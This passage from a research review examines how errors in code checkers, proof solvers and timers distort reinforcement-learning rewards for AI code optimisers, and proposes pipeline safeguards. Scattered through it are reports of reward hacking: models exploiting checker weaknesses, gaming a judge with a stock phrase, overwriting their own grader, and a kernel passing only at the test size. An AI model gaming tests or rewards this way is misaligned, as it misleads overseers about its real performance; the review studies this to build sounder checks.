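In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on Python programming problems. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 problems, and randomly flipped the test verdicts with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

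| Correct programs passed (s) | Wrong programs passed (f) | s − f | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The gains shrink roughly in line with s − f, and a slightly negative s − f was enough to make the model lose its ability to solve the problems.

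By the formula, the two checkers with s − f = 0.3 should have done equally well, but the one that made only false rejects did better. If the model began with the same success rate on the training problems, that checker passed about 4% of its programs, all of them correct. The checker that made only false accepts passed about 74%, of which only about one in six was correct. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a rare pass a large score, so early in training this probably helped the false-reject checker more.

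Rad and colleagues predict that random errors change only the speed of learning. With s − f = 0.5, for example, training should take about twice as many steps to reach the same result. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and Gupta and Joshi found evidence that errors can also worsen the final result. Many training systems penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and a reward weakened by errors may not overcome that penalty.

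Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. In one of the surveyed studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, and 75.9% after training with no flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards on 30%, although s − f was still 0.4.

### Errors that favour easy rewrites

A proof checker misses some correct rewrites more often than others. Suppose a simple rewrite earns a reward of 0.2 when proved, and the checker proves it 95% of the time, while a deeper one earns 0.4 but the checker proves it only 30% of the time. If an unproved rewrite earns nothing, the simple one earns 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 on average and the deeper one earns 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. Training then favours the less useful rewrite, even though both are correct and the checker has never accepted a wrong program. The deeper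 rewrite would earn more only if the checker proved it more than 47.5% of the time.

In a large GRPO group with equal numbers of the two rewrites, the mean reward is 0.155. A deeper rewrite scores 0.245 above the mean when the proof succeeds and 0.155 below it the 70% of the time that the proof does not succeed. On average, the deeper rewrite scores 0.035 below the mean and the simple rewrite scores 0.035 above it.

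The reversal happens only if the two kinds of rewrite are compared on the same program. Suppose instead that the checker proves 95% of all correct rewrites of short functions and 30% of all correct rewrites of long ones. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the better rewrite of each function still earns more reward, but the model learns less from the long functions. This pattern seems likely in practice. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker for reasoning problems that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

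Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed that models readily learn to avoid false rejects. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then made the checker reject every answer written in English, so almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

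These models lost nothing by changing language, because a sum has the same answer in Chinese. An optimiser that learns to avoid rewrites that its checker can't prove equivalent, however, may have to give up the largest speed-ups. Ye and colleagues write that a fast rewrite may be too hard to prove within the search budget, while one that is easy to prove may bring little speed-up. They add that in earlier work on writing verified code from scratch, the need for a proof could push agents towards simple programs.

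### Why selection multiplies false accepts

Suppose an optimiser writes forty correct programs, each 1.2 times as fast as the original, and one wrong program that runs 50 times as fast because it skips most of the work. If the checker passes all of them, a search that keeps the fastest program keeps the wrong one. The wrong program's speed-up of 50 also exceeds the sum of the forty correct speed-ups, which is 48.

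Consider a GRPO group where the reward is the speed-up. If fifteen correct programs each have a speed-up of 1.2 and one wrong program is accepted with a speed-up of 50, the mean reward is 4.25. The wrong program's reward is 45.75 above the mean and each correct program's is 3.05 below it, so training makes the correct optimisations less likely.

Even if only 2% of an optimiser's programs are false accepts of this kind, the fastest of forty will be one of them about 55% of the time. Training on these rewards then makes such false accepts more common, so an error rate measured before training soon becomes out of date.

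Egashira and colleagues studied this growth by making their arithmetic checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Answers with the word always earned a reward of 1, while other answers at first earned it only about 20% of the time. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its working with that word, and the share of correct answers levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

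The researchers could partly predict which phrases would do this by measuring how much better or worse than average the answers containing each phrase were before training. Rewarding a common phrase that went with bad answers usually led to collapse. If the common phrase went with good answers, learning only stalled, because eventually almost every answer earned the full reward and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Rare phrases that went with bad answers disappeared.

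In another experiment, the same researchers used a checker with a tolerance, as tests of GPU kernels do. It accepted any answer within a set percentage of the right one, above or below. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to aim too high or too low.

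Language models acting as judges can have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. In one study described by Gupta and Joshi, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase. After training against this judge, a model produced only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. A judge's accuracy is only a rough guide to its value in training. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

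False accepts don't always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi also describe training on short Python problems whose tests missed many faults. The tests passed 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong on inspection. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems. False accepts didn't increase over 800 steps, apparently because the model learned no trick that worked across problems. By contrast, a small model that could overwrite its own grader ended up cheating in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems.

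Code optimisers are probably at greater risk than the models in these experiments, because a speed reward can give a wrongly accepted program much more than a correct one, while a pass-or-fail reward gives it no more. GPT-5.5's ReLU program, for example, returned its input unchanged and had a recorded speed-up of 374 times. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

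### What should an inconclusive verdict earn?

When the solver timed out on a rewrite, *LLM VeriOpt* gave it zero speed reward, the same as a refuted one. This falsely rejects every correct rewrite the solver can't settle, and teaches the model to prefer rewrites that are easy to prove.

Leaving inconclusive answers out of training skews the data in another way, because counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts at a difficult rewrite are correct, and the checker proves 15 of the correct ones, refutes 45 of the wrong ones and leaves 40 undecided.

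| Treatment of the 40 undecided attempts | Attempts counted | Passes | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Leave them out | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Count them as passes | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The true success rate is 50%. Leaving out the undecided attempts makes this rewrite look half as promising as it is, which is still better than counting them as failures. Counting them as passes comes closest here, but it would reward the model for writing code so complicated that the solver can't finish checking it.

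Leaving answers out also shrinks the data. If a checker settles only two answers in a group of eight, GRPO has to estimate the mean reward from those two. If it settles only one, there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers can avoid most inconclusive verdicts by selecting programs in advance. *LLM VeriOpt*, for example, trained only on functions whose reference optimisation Alive2 could prove correct. But then the model gets little or no practice on code that is hard to verify.

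No published experiment seems to compare these treatments for equivalence proofs. The closest evidence concerns answers cut off by a length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that scoring these as failures adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long, perhaps because a short limit cuts off more answers that would have been correct.

Strict checking can greatly reduce coverage. In their audit of GPU kernels, Li and colleagues recorded "inconclusive" as a separate outcome, along with its cause, such as a reference whose own rounding errors were too large to set a sensible tolerance. A failure of the audit's tools never counted against a kernel, but an inconclusive check didn't cancel a fault that another check had found. When they used this audit to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks, it supplied a kernel for only 62. Separate labels marked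 60 of these as clean and one as unsafe, and one had no label. The six ordinary validators supplied kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels were unsafe. If the strict audit had been used to assign rewards, 170 tasks would have had no positive examples.

### Timing a program against itself

Even with a perfect equivalence checker, the measured speeds would still contain errors. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in PIE's test of 500 pairs of identical programs, the average apparent speed-up was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36. For the top 5% of pairs, the figure was 1.91.

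Averaging speed-up ratios can produce an apparent speed-up from noise alone. If two programs are equally fast but one happens to take twice as long in a run, the measured speed-up is 2 or 0.5, depending on which program was slow. The arithmetic mean of these two ratios is 1.25. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1, so it avoids this bias.

The formula for checker errors also applies to timing. Suppose measured speed-ups are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the reward is 1 for any measurement above 1. An exact copy then earns the reward half the time, and a rewrite that is really 5% faster earns it 56% of the time. The difference s − f is only 0.06, so the model would learn very slowly to prefer the faster program. Averaging 30 independent measurements would raise the faster program's rate from 56% to 78%, while the copy's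 would stay at 50%.

Shypula and colleagues avoided timing noise by running programs in gem5, a processor simulator that always gives the same time for the same program and input. They needed more than 42 million simulations to label their data. The times apply to the simulated processor rather than to a particular real machine.

On real hardware, timing errors in successive runs are often related, because a computer may warm up or become busier during a session. Suppose each run takes 1 millisecond longer than the last, and two identical programs, A and B, run in the order A, A, B, B. Their times are 100, 101, 102 and 103 milliseconds, so B looks 2 milliseconds slower on average. In the order A, B, B, A, both average 101.5 milliseconds. This balanced order removes the effect of a steady drift, and repeating it reduces the effect of random fluctuations.

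Timing the reference against a second copy of itself shows whether the set-up is reliable enough to measure speed-ups. Li and colleagues use 10 warm-up runs and then 60 timed runs of each copy, in balanced order. They accept the set-up only if the times vary by no more than 5%, the order of the runs has little effect, and the estimated ratio of the copies' times has a narrow range of uncertainty that includes 1. If the test fails, they withhold the speed-up but keep the verdict on correctness. The test can't detect a program that cheats the timer, for example by doing part of its work outside the timed period.

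Many existing labels come from much weaker measurements. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks. Each task came with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Two of the benchmarks had timed each program only once. When they ran every program 30 times, only 94 of the "faster" solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster, and chance may explain some of those.

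Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the remaining pairs by hand and found two causes besides poor timing. In 99 pairs, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement; one only listed the same conditions in a different order. The other 209 contained changes that should have helped, but the test inputs were too small to show it. With more demanding inputs written by language models, about a quarter of the pairs that had previously shown no difference had a significant speed-up. A model trained on the original labels would therefore learn from rewrites that are labelled as optimisations but bring no gain, and a reward based on the original tests would miss many real optimisations.

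*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical test into the score. For each input, it runs both programs once to warm up and then several more times. It credits the measured speed-up or slowdown only if a rank test on the running times is significant at the 10% level, and otherwise scores the rewrite as 1. An exact copy usually scores 1, but it would still get credit for a small speed-up on roughly one input in ten, because the benchmark tests whichever direction the measurements favour. A real gain that is too small to detect also scores 1.

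An optimiser's output can vary far more between attempts than the timer's readings do. On one task that Budanaz and colleagues gave the same agent 20 times, its programs ran between 0.51 and 100 times as fast as the original, because it used four different algorithms. From this variation they estimate that comparing two agents on 40 tasks, with one attempt per task, can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times. Comparisons of trained optimisers have the same problem if they use only a few attempts per task.

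### Can a model learn from measured speed?

Chambon and colleagues trained models at Meta to write competitive-programming solutions from scratch, and found that adding running time to the reward achieved little on its own. They rebuilt the training system in three stages: measuring speed, turning it into a reward, and training on that reward.

The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the result. The researchers added larger inputs and, for training on speed, kept 1,302 problems on which human solutions took clearly different times. They also moved timing from the machines that were training the model to a separate, isolated service. On the training machines, timing the same program again changed its rank among human solutions by an average of 41 percentage points. On the isolated service, the rank they used for scoring changed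 by about 3 points.

They then compared ways of combining speed with correctness. Rewarding speed alone produced a model that solved no problems. Adding separate rewards for correctness and speed also did badly, because a fast but wrong program could still earn some reward. The best version gave a high reward to programs that were correct and had an average rank across the tests within the top 30% of human solutions, and a low one to all others. Rewards that rose gradually with rank did worse, and the researchers believe that using a few coarse reward levels keeps some timing noise out of training.

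The training stage used larger batches to average out errors. It also discarded answers more than 30 training steps old, partly because the state of the timing service might have changed since it measured them.

The table shows the percentage of a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts that met each standard. The last three columns count only correct programs that met the column's minimum speed relative to human solutions.

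| Reward | Correct | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Correctness and running time, improved tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Correct and in the top 30%, improved tests | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |

With the same improved tests, rewarding running time directly gained about one point at the top-50% standard and lost almost four points of correctness, while the threshold reward gained more than ten points and lost less than one point of correctness. The difference in speed is much larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which the researchers put at about 1.4 points either way. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts in the top half rose from 30.7% with the original reward to 50.4% with the new one.

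The choice of problems also mattered. When the researchers trained with the same kind of reward on problems where running times barely differed, the share of attempts in the top 30% was 43.5% lower after 5,000 steps. This fits the timing example above, since a model learns little from a reward for speed if noise determines most of the comparisons.

In 82.9% of comparisons on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, the larger model's typical correct solution was faster than that of the model trained only for correctness. The larger model's share of correct attempts was slightly lower, at 53.9% compared with 56.4%.

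Chambon and colleagues also tested what happens if the timing service runs faster or slower than when it timed the human solutions, by rescaling the recorded times and ranking the programs again. The order of the training methods mostly stayed the same. In the slow settings, the models trained for speed met the standards up to two or three times as often as the one trained only for correctness. In the fast settings, many ordinary programs ranked among the best, and the speed-trained models' advantage at the top-50% standard shrank to about 15%.

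This test changed only the evaluation, so it doesn't show that a model could learn from a degraded timer. It also shifted all the recorded times by the same rule, which can't reproduce the random differences between runs that made the training machines' timings unusable.

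## How can a training pipeline limit the distortion?

A training pipeline can apply several safeguards in sequence, so that one catches errors another lets through. A rewrite would go through six steps:

1. Compare it with the reference program and with earlier rewrites, and give copies no reward.
2. Run cheap tests and reject it at the first difference.
3. Use a solver or proof checker to find out whether the two programs agree on every allowed input.
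4. If that gives no answer, record the verdict as inconclusive.
5. Time the rewrite and reward only a gain larger than the timing noise.
6. When somebody needs the program, supply the reference unless the rewrite has a proof.

None of the systems described so far uses all six steps in training. As an example, take this rewrite of `count_top`, the function that counts how often the largest number in a list occurs. The original searches for the maximum again for every item. The rewrite searches once and has a guard for empty lists:

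```
def count_top(v):
    if not v: return 0
    m = max(v)
    n = 0
    for x in v:
        if x == m: n += 1
    return n
```

### Copies and cheap tests

A pipeline can find copies that aren't obvious by comparing compiled programs, as Trivial Compiler Equivalence does. A rewrite that compiles to the same machine code as the original can't be faster. This check would still miss some tricks, such as GPT-5's kernel that added zeros, which compiles to different code from the reference.

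Tehrani and colleagues checked for duplicate kernels while training GPT-5. Before evaluating a kernel, their system stripped its comments, standardised its formatting and looked it up in a cache of earlier results. Over three weeks, the share of kernels already in the cache reached about 16%, which saved 227.6 hours of evaluation. But a duplicate received the stored result, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if duplicates get no reward. *LLM VeriOpt* gave copies no reward in its last stage of training, but the model had almost stopped copying by then.

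Giving a copy a reward of 0 has a different effect from dropping it from the training data. Suppose a GRPO group contains two copies, a wrong program that earns 0 and a faster correct one that earns 1. If the copies also earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and each copy scores −0.25, so training makes copying less likely. If the pipeline drops the copies, the mean of the other two answers is 0.5 and the copies get no score, so training doesn't directly discourage them. A pipeline should therefore skip the compute-heavy checks for a copy but keep it in the group with a reward of 0.

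The next step is testing. The test inputs for `count_top` should include an empty list, because the rewrite lacks the guard and would crash on one. Adding more random inputs is a poor way to find such cases. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, tested 838 published GPU kernels written by AI systems. Five random inputs exposed failures in 177 of the kernels, and 32 exposed failures in 179. When the 32 inputs had unusual values, such as zeros or very large numbers, 309 kernels failed.

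Broader tests can also reject good programs. The number of failures rose to 692 when the researchers added 16-bit inputs, but most of the additional failures came from kernels that don't accept 16-bit inputs, a format their developers may never have promised to support. Very large inputs can also make a correct kernel fail. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) added up 4,096 products of positive and negative numbers. With inputs 300 times the usual size, rounding alone pushed a correct kernel's result outside the tolerance.

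A few well-chosen test inputs can catch more faults than a larger number of random ones. Du and colleagues made thousands of faulty kernels and looked for the inputs that exposed the most faults. Two inputs per task, typically one random and one aimed at a particular weakness, caught 94.8% of the faults that had not been used to choose the inputs, while five random inputs caught 82.9%. Many projects use tests as a training reward, but these two studies tried their improved tests only on finished kernels and mutants.

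### Proofs and undecided cases

A proof by induction can cover lists of every length, which tests can't. For `count_top`, the proof has to show that `m` remains the maximum throughout the loop, which is true because the loop never changes the list.

Proofs are expensive, so cheaper steps should come first. Proving 10,000 rewrites of code without loops would cost about $14,700 at Trivet's average of $1.47 each. A pipeline should also estimate a rewrite's speed before attempting a proof, as LPO does, because a rewrite that gains nothing doesn't need one. Researchers have tested solver verdicts in training, most thoroughly in *LLM VeriOpt*. Its final model did better on proved answers and estimated speed than models trained only by supervised learning on the same data, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the rest of the reinforcement learning.

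When a proof attempt times out, the result is inconclusive, but *LLM VeriOpt* treated it as a refutation. If a pipeline records timeouts separately, researchers can retry those rewrites with a stronger prover and see which kinds of rewrite the checker repeatedly fails to settle.

The best evidence on what is lost by abstaining comes from selection, not training. In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues used their strict audit to choose among five existing kernels for each of 232 tasks, supplying none if no kernel passed. They compared this with taking the first kernel that an ordinary validator accepted. Human reviewers then labelled the chosen kernels, counting a kernel as unsafe if it gave wrong results or passed its main calculation to a library without declaring it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

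| Checker | Tasks covered | Unsafe, as a share of kernels supplied | Kernels not labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict audit | 62 (26.7%) | 1.6–3.2% | 60–61 |
| CUDA-Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 15.1% | 79 |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 29.9% | 117 |
| DeepReinforce | 171 (73.7%) | 30.4% | 119 |
| robust-kbench | 173 (74.6%) | 40.5% | 103 |
| KernelBench | 183 (78.9%) | 35.0% | 119 |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 34.8% | 137 |

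The audit's unsafe share is a range because one kernel had no label. Every ordinary validator supplied more good kernels than the audit did, but also many more bad ones. CUDA-Agent's validator, for example, supplied about 18 more good kernels and 13 more bad ones, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a bad kernel is less than about one and a half times the benefit of a good one. The harm may be much greater in a training reward, because a model can learn to repeat whatever made a bad kernel pass.

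Most of the lost coverage came from inconclusive cases. Of the 1,160 kernels, 184 passed the audit, 187 failed and 789 were inconclusive. Better evidence about those 789 might recover many tasks, but treating them all as passes would be risky because human reviewers in the main audit found defects in eight of the 19 inconclusive kernels they examined.

The choice of checker mattered much more than how the researchers chose among the kernels it accepted. Replacing an ordinary validator with the audit reduced the share of tasks that received an unsafe kernel by 30.9 percentage points on average. Taking the fastest accepted kernel instead of the first changed it by only 0.8 points. The first figure is biased in the audit's favour because the audit's own labels determined which kernels counted as unsafe, so the audit could never select one.

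### Paying only for measurable speed

On a list of 1,000 numbers, the new `count_top` replaces 1,000 searches with one, which any reasonable timer would detect, but on a list of three the saving would be too small to distinguish from timing noise. A pipeline therefore needs inputs that make programs run long enough to time reliably. Tehrani and colleagues dropped every training task whose reference program ran in less than a millisecond.

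Speed thresholds are the safeguard with the best evidence from training. Chambon and colleagues got much faster programs by rewarding only those above a speed threshold. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports a similar comparison for GPU kernels. The model normally earned fixed rewards for reaching set levels of performance. When the researchers trained it on the raw ratio of running times instead, its kernels were correct about as often, but the gain in speed was much smaller.

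Other projects reduce the effect of noise without changing the number of steps. *CUDA-L1* (2025) takes the median of averages from several groups of runs, then rounds the speed-up towards 1, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00. The rounding changes the speed-up by less than 0.01, so it can't remove larger fluctuations, and the median probably helps more.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a reward that rises very slowly at first. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles and another 1 if it passes the tests. If it has a speed-up s of at least 1, it also earns

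min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5).

A speed-up of 1.05 adds only 0.002 to the reward and one of 1.2 adds 0.026, while doubling the speed adds 0.375, so timing noise of a few per cent hardly changes the reward. But copying remains attractive, because a correct kernel with no speed-up still earns 1.4, while one that compiles but gives wrong results earns 0.4. If a failed attempt to double the speed produces a wrong kernel, the attempt must succeed more than 73% of the time to earn more on average than copying.

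A stricter rule would subtract the noise from a measured speed-up before rewarding it. If the measured speed-ups of identical programs reach 1.05, a rewrite measured at 1.04 would get no reward and one measured at 1.20 would be rewarded for 0.15. Budanaz and colleagues use a significance test similarly, but to score a benchmark rather than train a model.

Strict timing rules can leave few speed-ups to reward. Li and colleagues timed reference programs against themselves and withheld 394 of 577 speed-ups because the timings were too unstable. They used a shared machine whose processor speed could vary, so a dedicated one might give more stable timings. In the selection experiment, only six of the 232 tasks ended up with a kernel that passed the audit and showed a credible speed-up.

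### Falling back to the old program

If the new `count_top` has not been proved equivalent, the pipeline can return the original. The user loses the speed-up but gets a program that behaves as before. *LLM VeriOpt* used this fallback when measuring its final results, but not during training. It protects users from rewrites that the verifier rejects or can't decide on, but not from incorrect rewrites that the verifier accepts.

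If a kernel fails to build, the pipeline itself should switch to PyTorch, and only after calculating the reward. Some of the CUDA-L1 kernels in the *KernelAudit* study failed to build and fell back on PyTorch. If the pipeline rewards the resulting correct answers, the model gets credit for a kernel that never ran.

### Keeping rewrites that earn nothing

These rules could discard useful intermediate steps, such as adding the line `m = max(v)` to `count_top` before using `m` inside the loop.

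The pipeline can keep such a rewrite in an archive without rewarding it, so that later attempts can start from it. The duplicate check should determine only the rewrite's reward, not whether it enters the archive. In a C version of `count_top`, for example, an optimising compiler might delete the unused line, so the first edit would compile to the same code as the original. A pipeline that discarded every such duplicate would lose that edit, which it needs as a step towards later rewrites.

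When rewarding later attempts, the pipeline should compare them with the original program, not with the archived version they started from. Otherwise a model could add a slow line, remove it in the next attempt and be rewarded for the speed-up. Comparing outputs with the original also prevents small rounding differences from building up over many steps.

The closest test of this idea is KernelPro, a system that searches a tree of kernel versions without training a model. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) gives its scoring rule. A correct kernel scores the natural logarithm of its speed-up, a wrong one scores −2, and one that crashes or doesn't compile scores −3. A correct rewrite that runs at the same speed therefore scores 0 and stays in the tree. A correct kernel would have to be more than seven times slower than the reference to score below a wrong one.

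Two other projects use parts of the same design. Tehrani and colleagues keep an archive of earlier kernels that GPT-5 can use as starting points. The archive usually supplies a correct kernel, with faster ones more likely to be chosen, but one request in ten returns a faulty kernel with its error message. So far, the model has used the archive only after training. Zhou and colleagues put earlier circuit designs into the prompts during training, but their reward function gave copies high scores.

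According to *daVinci-kernel* (2026), large speed-ups usually need several coordinated changes, yet many valid changes have no effect on running time. Its training reward follows the one in *DR. KERNEL*, so a correct rewrite that is no faster still earns a reward of at least 2. None of these four projects trains a model using both an archive and a reward that gives such rewrites nothing, so their results don't show whether that combination would help.

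### Grading the checker with mutants

All these steps depend on the checker, and a pipeline can use mutants to measure how often the checker is wrong. Changing `n += 1` to `n += 2` in the new `count_top` makes it return 2 for the list [5], where the original returns 1, so a checker that passes this mutant has made a false accept. Changing `x == m` to `x >= m` doesn't affect the output, because no number in the list is larger than the maximum, so a checker that fails this mutant has made a false reject.

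Du and colleagues graded KernelBench's check by applying 124 mutation rules to correct kernels for 188 tasks. They counted only the 7,384 mutants that failed on a known input where the correct kernel passed. The check, which used five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 1,248 of these mutants, a false-accept rate of 16.9%.

The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. The check missed 8.7% of mutants with changed arithmetic, 22.9% of those with faults at the edges of arrays or loops, 27.8% of those in which threads no longer waited for each other properly, and 78.6% of those with reduced precision. Some of the reduced-precision mutants may be acceptable, since a tolerance is meant to allow small rounding errors.

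The researchers left out another 869 mutants for which they had found no such input. If all of these were faulty, the false-accept rate would be 25.7%. The range is much wider in *KernelMutate*. Five random inputs caught 539 mutants and missed 77 that Li and colleagues later showed to behave differently from the original kernel, so the false-accept rate was 12.5%. Another 450 mutants remained unresolved, and if all of them were faulty, the rate would be 49%. A checker's false-accept rate should therefore be reported with the number of unresolved mutants.

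Measuring false rejects requires programs proved equivalent. Mutants that compile to the same code as the original are too easy, because they run the same instructions and will pass almost any test. Better controls are equivalent programs that compile differently, such as rewrites proved by Alive2 or the pairs that Ye and colleagues proved in Lean.

Small sets of controls can make a checker look better than it is. Li and colleagues ran 11 test sets on 10 kernels with planted bugs and 16 labelled correct. All 11 test sets caught every bug. Seven rejected none of the kernels labelled correct, while the other four rejected between one and seven. Many rejections came from numbers close to the largest the format can hold, and the researchers could not tell whether these kernels were at fault.

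Catching ten bugs out of ten is weak evidence that a checker rarely misses one. If a checker accepts a faulty program with probability p, the chance of no false accepts in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When no false accepts occur, setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on p. The bound is 26% for ten trials, about 1% for 300 and about 0.1% for 3,000. The trials should use many different programs, because a checker is likely to have the same blind spots across 300 mutants of one function.

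Even a false-accept rate of 1% can leave many errors among the accepted programs. Suppose 5% of a model's rewrites are correct and the checker passes 90% of these. Of 10,000 rewrites, it would accept 450 correct ones and 95 wrong ones, so about 17% of the rewards would go to wrong programs.

### Using missed mutants to improve the tests

Researchers can also use mutants that survive the tests to decide what to test next. Ye and colleagues use this approach in Aqueduct, a system that ports C, C++, Go and Rust programs to Lean. Agents write tests that compare each port with its original program. The system then inserts small faults, and the next round of tests targets any that the last round missed. Better tests reveal more mistakes in the port, which other agents then repair.

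Removing this feedback lowered the share of the original programs' behaviour that the ports reproduced from 87.68% to about 77.6%, a drop of 10.05 percentage points. Removing information about which parts of the code the tests had run lowered it almost as much, by 9.80 points. This is good evidence that mutants can improve a working system, but the experiment didn't train a model. The tests also check whether a port matches its original, while Lean proofs check the later optimisations.

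The researchers also compared the agents' tests with those of ProgramBench, the benchmark that supplied the programs. On 36 mutants from nine projects, the agents' tests caught 28 and the benchmark's caught 17, including one that the agents' tests missed. In a larger check of 190 mutants from 25 projects, the agents' tests caught only 101 (53.2%). The researchers don't describe any screening for equivalent mutants, so some survivors may have been impossible to catch.

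A description of common faults may be more useful to a test writer than a list of examples. Du and colleagues had a language model write inputs to catch 1,154 mutants that KernelBench's check had missed. Its inputs caught 42.9% when it had only a warning that the tests might miss subtle bugs. They caught 61.0% when it had a description of the main kinds of fault and of how large the inputs could safely be, although it also wrote more sets of inputs. When it could also see some of the mutated code, they caught 57.3%, perhaps because it concentrated on those examples.

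Mutants can also show how much each part of a stronger check contributes. *KernelBench-Verified* uses new inputs and a tighter tolerance. Du and colleagues found that together these raised the share of mutants caught by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. Because the new inputs only change the size or sign of the original numbers, they can't expose faults that appear only in arrays of a different shape.

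### Will the grade hold during training?

A low false-accept rate on mutants may not carry over to the programs that a trained optimiser writes. Mutation rules make small changes without regard to the checker, while training pushes the optimiser towards whatever the checker accepts. For example, a rule that swaps one operator for another would be very unlikely to produce GPT-5.5's ReLU program, which returned its input unchanged only at the exact size used in the test.

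A checker graded on single operations may also do much worse on some larger programs, such as whole neural networks. When Du and colleagues put mutants into whole networks, tests with the usual inputs missed 90% of the mutants in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but only 11% in ResNet-18. Some of the missed mutants may have been equivalent, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

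The researchers also checked on a small scale whether their mutants resemble real mistakes. They had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 tasks, and three were wrong. One failed to compile, and the other two contained kinds of fault that the mutation rules cover. Two faults are too few to show that the rules cover most real mistakes, and this model had not trained against the checker.

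Researchers could grade the checker again during training, using the optimiser's own programs. At regular intervals, they would take a random sample of the rewrites that had earned a reward and examine them with a slower, stricter method that plays no part in the reward. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did something similar in *Omokage* when they looked for bugs in finished GPU programs that had passed their tests. If the stricter method could be relied on to find errors and found none in 300 randomly chosen rewrites, the 1% bound would apply to the rewrites being rewarded at that point in training. The check would need repeating as the optimiser changed.
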